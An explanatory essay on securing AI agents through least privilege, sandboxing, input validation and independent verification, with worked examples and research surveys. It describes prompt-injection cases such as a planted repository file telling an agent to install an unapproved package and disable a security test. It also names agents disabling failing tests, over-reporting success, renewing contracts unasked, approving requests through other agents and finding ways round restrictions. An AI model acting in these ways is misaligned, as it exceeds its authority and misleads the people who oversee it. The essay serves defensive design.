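# Least privilege, isolation, input validation and independent checking as security defaults for AI agents

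## AI agents, untrusted input and the four defaults

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change files, send messages or call services. If a chatbot misreads a web page, its user gets a wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may delete a folder or send a private document to a stranger. Agents read a lot of material that strangers can write, such as web pages, incoming email and shared code, and they usually act with the permissions of the person or company that runs them.

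Security engineers address this with protections much older than language models. Four recur in work on agents: least privilege, isolation, input validation, and the rule that an agent does not verify its own security-sensitive operations. A developer can offer any of these as an optional extra or turn it on by default.

### The agent loop

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces text, and that is all it does. A separate and quite ordinary program, the harness, passes text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle between them for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

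1. The user types a request.
2. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model will read at this step. Besides the request, it holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and notes on the working folder and on what the agent may do there.
3. The model reads the context and produces either a closing message for the user or a proposed tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
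4. If the model has proposed a call, the harness executes it.
5. The harness appends the result to the context and sends the whole of it back to the model, which resumes at step 3.

One request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The context keeps growing unless the harness condenses it to save room, so a sentence from the fourth file is normally still in the context when the model writes its fortieth command.

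The model can only propose an action on a file, and program code can refuse the proposal before it is executed. A policy gate applies fixed rules at this point, outside the model, to allow each proposed action, refuse it or pass it to a person. The end of the loop is less well guarded. The loop stops when the model writes its closing message, such as "I added the file you asked for", and no step compares that message with what is on the disk.

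### Instructions and data in one stream

Before the model reads the context, software converts it into a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. The sequence contains the user's request and every web page and file the agent has opened. Codex labels each item in its starting prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) and marks tool results separately. Such labels influence the model but don't guarantee how it behaves. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels and similar markers as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

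Older software can keep instructions separate from data. In the 1990s attackers learned to type database commands into web forms and have the database run them, which is known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the program's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model there are no instructions or data, "only ever 'next token'", and every attempt to mark some of the text as data tries to impose a distinction that the technology does not have.

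In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes the order in which developers intend agents to trust their inputs: the developer's instructions first, then those of the operator who deploys the agent, then the user's, and last whatever the environment returns through tools. But according to Chu, most agents implicitly place a high degree of trust in tool results, because these typically enter the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them.

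*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that agents are useful partly because they follow instructions they find in data. For example, an agent may read a service's documentation to learn how to call it, and a coding agent may follow a project's notes on how to run its tests. Training a model to ignore every such instruction would therefore make it less useful. Developers need a dependable way to decide which of these instructions carry authority, and the paper lists this as an unsolved research problem.

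### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022, and early discussion was mostly about the direct form, in which the attacker is a user who, for example, gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions or reveal its hidden instructions. These attacks mostly put the chatbot's owner at risk.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system plants instructions in content that the model is likely to retrieve while working for someone else. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and applications of their own, and listed routes by which planted text can reach a model, including public web pages, email and imported code. They compared retrieving such text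 to running a stranger's program, because when a model acts on the text it retrieves, reading is close to executing. In an everyday example from David C, a recruiter's system uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

The two forms can overlap. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a hostile prompt that looked like routine work. Anthropic classes this as direct injection because the instructions came through the user, although the user was the victim. Checking whether the agent is doing what its user asked would not catch this attack, because the employee did submit the prompt.

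### The four defaults

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. This is fairly easy for conventional software. An Android app, for example, does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. But an agent's task comes from a user's request and may change partway through, so someone has to work out the right permissions each time. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) says the fundamental risk is that agents hold more authority than their tasks require, and that this authority is hard to cut back without breaking something they are supposed to do.

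Isolation means running an agent in an environment where its code can reach only chosen files, processes and network addresses. This environment is called a sandbox, and its limits on where data can go are called egress control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness does not provide isolation by itself. A sandbox may also not cover every tool an agent uses. The one Bolin describes applies to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, while tools from outside providers must enforce their own limits.

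Input validation means checking incoming data against rules before using it, and rejecting or restricting whatever fails. A rule might require a number to be within a certain range, or a package name to be on an approved list. This works well when someone can define acceptable input in advance. It works less well for free text because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, valid input can still contain hostile instructions.

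The fourth default, non-self-grading, means that an agent's own judgement or report never decides whether its security-sensitive operation is allowed or has succeeded. The usual way to implement this is separation of duties, which splits a sensitive operation so that no single party can both propose and approve it. UT Austin's course slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, explain that a defence that exists only in the prompt "asks the attacked component to police itself". According to OpenAI's guide, having a second model review the first is only a partial safeguard. The reviewer can notice ambiguity and recommend human review, but its verdict is only advice, and the guide also calls for an enforced limit wherever an action must never go through automatically.

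A protection is a default if it is on unless someone deliberately relaxes it. For example, the code-hosting company GitHub enables a firewall from the outset for its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, to block outbound connections to unauthorised hosts. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains how an organisation's administrators can extend the list of permitted hosts or turn the firewall off. A sandbox that ships switched off would not be a default, even if the manual recommended turning it on. It also matters who can relax a default, because one that anyone in a hurry can relax will not stay on for long. GitHub's settings let an organisation decide whether the administrators of individual repositories may add hosts of their own.

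### A worked example: the parser bug

An example in OpenAI's guide shows how the four defaults differ. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a parser bug in a private repository. The agent can read the code, run approved tests and submit its fix as a draft pull request, which must be reviewed before anyone merges it. It is not allowed to bypass security controls or deploy code to production. A file in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved outside package and disable a security test.

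The agent opens the file while looking for the bug, and the harness appends the file's contents to the context. If the model follows them, it proposes an installation command and an edit to the test settings. Without protection, the harness carries out both. The remaining tests pass, and the model gives a true but incomplete report that the parser works and the tests pass.

If least privilege is the only default in force, the agent can edit the parser and push to its own branch. GitHub restricts its agent to a single branch in this way. If the agent's permissions exclude the test settings and the list of dependencies, both planted changes fail. But the agent must still read the private code and write to the parser, so it could produce a harmful "fix" or disclose what it has read through any open channel. Narrow permissions can also cause a false denial, in which a protection wrongly blocks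 a legitimate action, because some parser fixes need a newer package or a changed test.

With isolation alone, the package may well install, because GitHub's recommended list of permitted hosts is meant to let its agent download dependencies. The package then runs inside the sandbox, where it cannot reach the developer's other files or send data to an address that isn't on the list. The sandbox also doesn't prevent the edit to the test settings, because those files are part of the project, which is inside the sandbox. The pull request then includes both changes. If someone merges it, the unapproved package will run in production, outside the agent's sandbox.

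Input validation stops only one part of the attack. Package names can be checked against an approved list, so validation rejects the dependency. The planted file gets through because it is an ordinary text file in an ordinary place and breaks no formatting rule. A filter could search it for suspicious phrases, but as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them. The instruction therefore reaches the model, and the security test is still at risk unless a rule also covers edits to test settings.

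Non-self-grading takes effect only when the agent presents its result. Instead of relying on the agent's report that the tests pass, a separate system runs the full set from a copy the agent cannot edit, and a person decides whether to merge the change. GitHub does not let its agent approve or merge its own pull requests, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the person who requested the work cannot approve it either. These checks should reveal the missing test. But a tired reviewer may overlook a new line in a list of packages, and review cannot undo the leak if the package has already sent the private code somewhere.

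OpenAI expects that an agent with all four defaults in force may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but that the effect will stop short of production. The defaults shrink the agent's blast radius, which is the harm it can still do after all enforced limits are applied. They do not stop the model from being fooled, and on this view the system is working when a policy gate blocks an attempt.

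### Attackers, users and the model's own misjudgement

In the parser bug example, an outside attacker causes the two tool calls by planting a file, but the same calls could happen without an attacker. Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by origin: external attackers, users who direct an agent to do harm through malice or carelessness, and models that take a harmful action nobody asked for. A developer who finds the security test slow might tell the agent to turn it off. Or the model might, unprompted, disable a failing test because that is the shortest way to a clean result, and add a package because it is convenient.

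In an OpenAI example of plain misjudgement, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do. Permissions attached to the payment tool would allow the renewal, so only permissions attached to the task would stop it.

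The defaults do not protect equally well against outsiders, careless users and the model's own mistakes. Input validation mainly protects against outsiders, since there is no hostile input to reject when the model has made its own mistake. A careless user may have the power to relax a default, which is a good reason to give someone else control of some settings. Least privilege and isolation depend least on the source of the problem. For example, a rule that the agent cannot edit the test settings applies no matter who or what prompted the edit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise aims to prevent prohibited actions regardless of their cause.

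How strict these limits should be depends on what one assumes about the model. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* assumes that the agent is benign but fallible and that the infrastructure works as designed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes nothing about the model's intentions and allows that it might attack the machinery that confines it. The second assumption is harder to build for, but Anthropic's experience gives some reason to adopt it. The company reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

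## The argument from established security principles

Engineers had rules for containing programs that misbehave long before language models existed. The oldest argument for the four defaults is that an agent is another such program, so the same rules should apply to it. This argument supports a rule only if the reasons for that rule also hold for agents.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) surveys ways to stop the users of a shared computer from reading or altering one another's files. It concedes that nobody knew how to build a flawless system, and offers eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Least privilege, complete mediation, fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege matter most for agents.

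"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two main reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact, which leaves fewer to audit after something goes wrong. Neither reason depends on why a program misbehaves, so both apply to AI agents.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. For an agent, the policy gate would have to cover every route to an action, including a script that the agent writes and then runs. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is hard to provide for agents. When a model proposes sending an email, the harness can identify the model as the source but cannot determine whether the user's sentence or a stranger's web page prompted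 the proposal. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An "always allow" button does this, so the permission a user gave in the morning still holds in the afternoon, after the agent has read a hostile file.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If someone forgets to permit a legitimate action, the user is refused and complains, whereas if someone forgets to forbid a dangerous action, the system allows it and nobody notices. A list of commands an agent may run is therefore safer than a list of commands it may not run. But an agent that is refused may try another route instead of complaining, and people will then discover the mistake only if they read the log of refusals.

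Separation of privilege means that an operation needs two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no "single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can compromise what they protect. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives bank deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons as examples. Deception is the most important of these risks for agents, because two keyholders who believe the same false message provide about as much protection as one.

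Saltzer and Schroeder described all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity had failed to thrive. The argument from decades of experience is therefore weakest for complete mediation, on which every policy gate depends.

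### The confused deputy

A program can do harm without breaking any access rule. In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics there in a file called STAT.
2. So that the compiler could write to STAT, the company gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
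3. SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records.
4. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw the licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy found that none of the obvious repairs worked. Banning output to other directories would block legitimate requests. Checking for the name BILL would protect only that file, and someone would have to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The company added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a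 file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission made some previously secure program vulnerable, and each new restriction stopped a legitimate program from working.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a token for STAT, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL could not supply a token for it, and typing the file's name would not grant access.

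An agent that sorts a company's email is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority over the mailbox, and a stranger's message names a document and an address to send it to. The mail server treats the resulting request as coming from an authorised agent.

Capabilities help here, but less than they helped Hardy. The compiler's code fixed which token went with which output, and user input couldn't change that. In an agent, the model selects which token to use while processing the attacker's text. If the task requires access to both the contracts folder and outgoing mail, a planted sentence may cause the model to email the contracts out. Capabilities limit what the attacker can reach, but something outside the model still has to control how the agent combines the access it legitimately has. Some newer designs attempt this by tracking where each piece of data came from.

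### Separation of duty

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, compared military computer security, which was mostly about secrecy, with the needs of businesses, which worried more about fraud and error. In their example of a company buying goods, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who could do all of these could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. The books would still balance, because one person would have written every entry, but they would not match the stock in the warehouse.

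If a coding agent writes a change, writes and runs the tests, and merges the result, the tests will tend to pass even when the change is wrong. GitHub separates these duties by limiting who may approve its agent's pull requests.

A company can apply separation of duty to each item instead of each job. For example, a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but never do both for the same voucher. This flexible version relies on knowing who counts as the same clerk. That is easy with people, but two copies of one model may have different names and still make the same mistakes.

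Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation of duty fails if the parties collude. Among employees, collusion requires a second person willing to risk being caught. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis that questions whether agents face this obstacle. According to the analysis, a human cannot approve their own request, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." Agents may not even need to collude, since one planted sentence can mislead both the agent making a request and the agent approving it.

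### Why an agent should not grade its own work

Suppose a planted file has persuaded an agent that a package is an approved security fix. The agent installs it, and the harness then prompts the agent to assess whether the installation was safe. The agent is likely to answer that the package is approved, because the planted text that led to the installation is still in its context, along with whatever the model wrote when it decided to install the package.

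This can happen without an attacker. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) consider an agent that writes a program from a specification and then writes its tests. The program and the tests both come from the agent's interpretation of the specification. If the agent wrongly believes that suspended users should keep their access, the program lets them in and the tests confirm that it does. Sion and April call this a common-mode failure, in which two things fail together because they share a cause.

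They give two more reasons for distrusting an agent's own tests. First, the agent stops as soon as any program passes its tests, and far more programs pass a given set of tests than meet the specification. Second, even an agent that understands the specification perfectly tests only the cases it has thought of, so a later change could break other cases without any test failing.

Relying on logs and test results instead of the agent's opinion doesn't solve the problem if the agent controls them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that the agent proposing a change should not also control the approval policy, the logging settings or the standard by which tests pass. Saltzer and Schroeder had noted the same weakness in records of break-ins, which a clever attacker can erase if the system stores them internally.

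A checker's usefulness also depends on what it checks. *Task-State Governance* (2026) observes that agents operating software through its screens often report success too early, because they mistake their own announcement of completion for a change in the software. It proposes a separate verifier that examines fresh screenshots to confirm that the requested change is visible and that the fields the agent was supposed to leave alone are unchanged. In the parser bug example, a checker would find the disabled security test only if it looked for changes other than the fix.

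An agent may still test its own work, which is an easy way to catch ordinary mistakes, but the result doesn't count as approval.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Adding a second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If an attack has to get past checks A and B, the probability that it succeeds is

P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

where the second term is B's miss rate among only those attacks that A has already missed. Suppose that A misses 5% of attacks and B misses 10%. If the checks are independent, the second term is B's usual 10%, and 0.5% of attacks get past both. But if B misses 80% of what A misses, 4% get past both. The table shows what this means for 10,000 attacks, of which A misses 500. It also includes a weaker check, C, that is independent of A.

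| Second check | Overall miss rate | Miss rate among A's 500 misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, independent of A | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| B, correlated with A | 10% | 80% | 400 |
| C, independent of A | 30% | 30% | 150 |

B catches 90% of all attacks in both cases, so testing it alone would not distinguish them. If B's errors are correlated with A's, C is the better partner for A, even though it looks much worse than B when tested alone. At worst, B misses everything that A misses, so 5% of attacks get past both and the second check adds nothing. An agent that reviews its own action in the same context is probably close to this worst case, at least when a planted text or a misreading caused the action.

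These rates also understate the danger from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the attacker needs about 140 attempts for an even chance of getting through at least once. At 4%, it takes about 17. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer.

More checks do not necessarily help. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety framework for generative AI, works out what happens when all the checks share a possible cause of failure. Let γ be the largest probability that the shared cause occurs, and suppose that otherwise the checks fail independently, with miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Then the probability that they all miss is at most

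γ + (ε₁ × ε₂ × …)

If γ is 1%, three checks that each miss 10% give a bound of 1.1%. Three more of the same quality lower it only to 1.0001%, and adding more checks can never bring the bound below 1%. A planted text that every check reads is one example of a shared cause of failure. Extra checks also block more legitimate actions. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of them, independently of the others, two checks block nearly 4% and six block over 11%.

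Security advice seldom includes figures for how much protection each layer adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes this advice because "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

### How independent are the checks?

Independence was hard to achieve even with human programmers. Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also reports that Nogueira and colleagues found a comparable result for language models, using twelve models and 224 problems. Combining programs from five different models by majority vote improved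 reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. If so, models may become worse at checking one another as they improve, even though each makes fewer mistakes. However, the paper mainly measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, which is different from the rate at which one security check misses what another has missed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) is more relevant because it studied models that judge agents' actions, and it also found correlated errors across vendors.

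Using a second model from another company is not enough to make a check independent. In an experiment by Sion and April, a verifier with a fresh context detected more deliberately planted faults than the agent's own tests did, but a verifier from another provider detected no more than the first verifier did. The agent's programs in that study were correct and its tests were merely incomplete, so the result is weak evidence about whether a different model would catch a shared misreading.

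Sion and April divide independence into three parts, adapting a standard for critical software. A verifier is technically independent if it has no access to the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may also be a different model. It is managerially independent if the builder's loop cannot start, configure or stop it. The third part concerns incentives, since a verifier that its developers reward for a smooth release has the same reason to approve as the builder does. A second model that the builder calls as a tool and gives a summary of its work lacks at least technical and managerial independence.

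A policy gate is a more promising check to pair with a model because it works differently. It doesn't interpret prose, so persuasive wording doesn't affect it, and it fails mostly where nobody wrote the right rule. Its failures may still not be independent of the model's, because an attacker who knows the rules can look for a harmful action that they permit and then get the model to take it.

### Do the principles transfer to agents?

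In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should adopt the classical principles explicitly. They note that many earlier defences for agents already follow at least one of these principles without naming it. In their design, AgentSandbox, a permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never communicates with the outside world. For each task it creates a temporary agent, which receives only the data the task needs and disappears afterwards. A fixed filter checks everything the temporary agent sends or receives.

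AgentSandbox was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 realistic tasks with planted attacks. Across the four groups of tasks, attacks succeeded 27% to 74% of the time without a defence and 1% to 7% of the time with AgentSandbox. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 84% to 82%. But the test was preliminary, with one kind of attack and models from 2024 and early 2025, and it doesn't show which of the principles was responsible for the improvement.

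Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. They also find the old principles useful, and for each of eleven real attacks on agents they identify at least one principle that the system violated. But it is easier to name the violated principle after an attack than to enforce it beforehand, and they describe several ways agents make enforcement hard.

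The first difficulty concerns the trusted computing base, the part of a system that its security depends on and that an attacker must not be able to influence. It traditionally consists of hardware and code that behave predictably. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as data that it will never execute. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine such a mark that works only with some probability. If a component correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. The researchers think provable security may be impossible in a system that relies on such a component.

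This objection applies to relying on the model for security, which the classical principles would also advise against. Jing, for instance, assumes that the agent is the adversary and keeps the policy gate, its rules and the log where the agent cannot change them, so the model is no longer part of the trusted base. The objection is stronger where a system can't do without the model's judgement, as may be the case when deciding what a task requires.

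Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who tells a browser agent to open issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, and comment that the work is done. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have known this before the user typed the request. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which calls for different permissions. The system could clear the agent's context before working out the new permissions, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. Or it could keep the context and set the new permissions while text from strangers is still in it. The agent may also discover that issue 745 depends on another issue, and a good summary would cover both.

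Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated part of this problem. They called changes to permissions during use "a severe complication", and pointed out that whether someone can reach a file also depends on whether that person can change the rules for reaching it, or change who may change them. They did not have to deal with permissions that depend on the meaning of an English sentence. Zhang and colleagues propose a component that writes data-sharing rules as prompts and improves them by trial and error. This saves users from writing the rules themselves, but it again requires trusting a language model, which only their fixed filter avoids.

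It is also unclear where to enforce the rules. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Some researchers instead apply the rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, where the difference is visible.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that takes up new instructions while it works to a program that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers do this all the time and manage the risk by checking which site each script came from and limiting what it can reach. Agents have no dependable equivalent of either measure. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the traditional principles still apply and can stop many attacks, but that some kinds of attack raise new problems.

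### Least autonomy

Least privilege also leaves a gap when several agents work together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to a sensitive file may still be able to approve another agent's access to it, or influence an agent that already has access. A review that checks each permission separately can miss this problem.

Parisel's remedy is to draw a map of influence. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages directly. To keep the map manageable, it includes only links that span a large enough distance within the organisation. The distance between two actions is

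d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. (Parisel calls d a "blast radius", but it measures how far apart two actions are and not how much harm an agent can do.) In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is one level below the top, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For two resources in different parts of Finance, D is 2 and the distance drops to about 0.05.

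An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that can be done by the agents it can influence, directly or through others. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- Someone has explicitly authorised every link on the map.
- No agent can influence another in a way that defeats an approval or joins areas that policy keeps apart.

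The last condition covers a case that least privilege would miss. One agent requests the release of something that a second agent controls, and the first can write to the queue of evidence that the second reads before deciding. Both agents have only reasonable permissions and stay within their individual limits, which Parisel sets at 0.5 in the example, but the first agent can influence the decision on its own request. The condition extends the ban on self-grading to groups of agents, and makes precise the worry about agents that approve their own requests through one another.

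The condition may be too strict for everyday use. A reviewer always has to read something the requester supplied, so many ordinary approvals between departments would fail. Parisel treats a failure as a reason for people to look at the arrangement, not as proof of danger. The theory also leaves out time and the order of events, and it assigns no distance between reading a file and deleting it, because both actions concern the same resource. Parisel has applied it only to an invented company. It requires someone to specify in advance what each agent can do and which areas must stay separate, so it doesn't help with permissions that become known only during the task.

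### From analogy to measurement

The analogy with older systems is most reliable where the conclusion doesn't depend on how a model behaves. An agent can't misuse a password that it doesn't have and can't obtain. If the agent can edit the log, the log is not independent evidence of what the agent did. Such conclusions hold for any program, including future models, provided that the limits are enforced. Enforcement needs testing in each system, since Saltzer and Schroeder reported that attempts to break into many different shared computers had all succeeded.

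Practical decisions depend on quantities that analogy cannot supply, such as how many legitimate tasks fail under narrow permissions, how often people approve requests without reading them, and how much a second check adds to the first. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

To find out how often checks miss the same attacks, researchers have to run all the checks on the same set of attacks and record which ones each check misses. This takes a lot of attacks, because only those that get past the first check show how often the second catches what the first misses. If check A misses 5% of 1,000 attacks, only 50 are left for measuring this. If check B then misses 40 of those 50, its true miss rate on attacks that get past A could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The figure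 would also apply only to the kinds of attack in the test, and attackers can use others.

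## Designs that give guarantees, and what cannot be validated

A test covers only the attacks included in it. Some protections instead come with an argument that they hold for every possible input, including attacks nobody has invented yet. These arguments rest on assumptions, and the protections usually prevent an agent from completing some legitimate tasks.

### What code can check exactly

Suppose an agent proposes a call to a payment tool. Before the harness executes the call, ordinary code can check that:

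- the amount is a number and the date is a date (types);
- the call has every required field and no others (a schema);
- the operation is on a closed list, such as "pay now" or "schedule";
- the amount is no more than €500;
- the attached invoice is inside the invoices folder.

Each check has a definite answer, and clever wording can't change it. The folder check needs the most care. A file system can contain links, which redirect from one location to another, so a path that starts in the invoices folder may end somewhere else. The code has to follow every link before comparing the final location with the permitted folder, and then open exactly the file it checked, in case someone changes a link in between.

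A payment of €499 to a fraudster passes all five checks. A closed list of approved suppliers would stop it, but the tool may also have a free-text field for a note to the supplier. Code can limit the note's length and characters, but it cannot decide exactly whether the note is harmless or gives away the terms of another contract, because that depends on what the note means.

### The comparison with SQL injection

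Parameterised queries protect a database by keeping a program's commands separate from the text a visitor enters. Nobody has to recognise an attack for this to work, so it works against new attacks too. Suppose an online shop looks up orders by surname. If a visitor types a database command instead, the database treats it as a surname, searches for it and finds no matching customer.

David C gives another example of the same kind of fix, in which some ARM processors tag each region of memory with its purpose and enforce the tag. Because a language model has no such separation to enforce, he doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix the confused compiler by giving it capabilities, but on this view developers can only make a model's confusion less likely and limit the harm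 it does. If the remaining risk is too high, they may have to do without the model.

The history of SQL injection also supports security defaults. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of leaks, and SQL injection is now rare. Agents could go through the same cycle if developers add protections only after breaches.

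Even a parameterised query does not check whether the visitor's text is true. A visitor who types another customer's surname will see that customer's orders unless a separate rule forbids it. Several of the designs below resemble parameterised queries in that they settle what the agent will do before it reads untrusted text, and need further rules for text that has the right form but the wrong content.

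### Why a filter on meaning must be incomplete

A filter could instead read the text and judge whether it is hostile. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove in *Conflux* that no such filter can always be right. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a document, and the document calls for a refund. It could have been written by a manager with authority over refunds, or by an outsider using exactly the same words. The filter receives the same request and the same text in either case, so a deterministic filter must return the same verdict. If it permits the refund, the outsider gets money without authority, and if it refuses, it wrongly denies the manager's legitimate instruction.

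The proof assumes that the filter has no information about who wrote the document, that an authorised person and an attacker could write the same words, and that the model may propose any action. Under these assumptions, no filter can both stop every unauthorised action and permit every authorised one. Randomness would not help, since the filter would permit the refund with the same probability whether an authorised person or an attacker wrote the words. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt conclude that such a filter cannot guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a filter that refuses everything does guarantee it.

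The proof identifies authorship as the missing information, and software outside the model can record it. The proof doesn't show how often filters fail in practice, which attack tests can measure. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that records of authorship and permissions cannot determine which of several permitted actions the user wants, so a useful system still needs the model or the user to choose.

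### Six patterns for restricting an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) believe that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they ask which restricted agents would still be useful. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

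| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never reads their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Get its own document misclassified |
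| Dual model | One model plans without reading untrusted text, and another reads it without tools | Change the value that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

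For example, suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, John Doe. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to John Doe. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient or a second email, but it can rewrite the whole message.

Map-reduce suits tasks with many documents, such as finding this month's invoices and forwarding them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a false "yes" and be forwarded, but it cannot affect how the system treats the other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the attacker could get the same result by replacing the file with an actual invoice.

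### The dual-model pattern

The dual-model pattern is older than the catalogue. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

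1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

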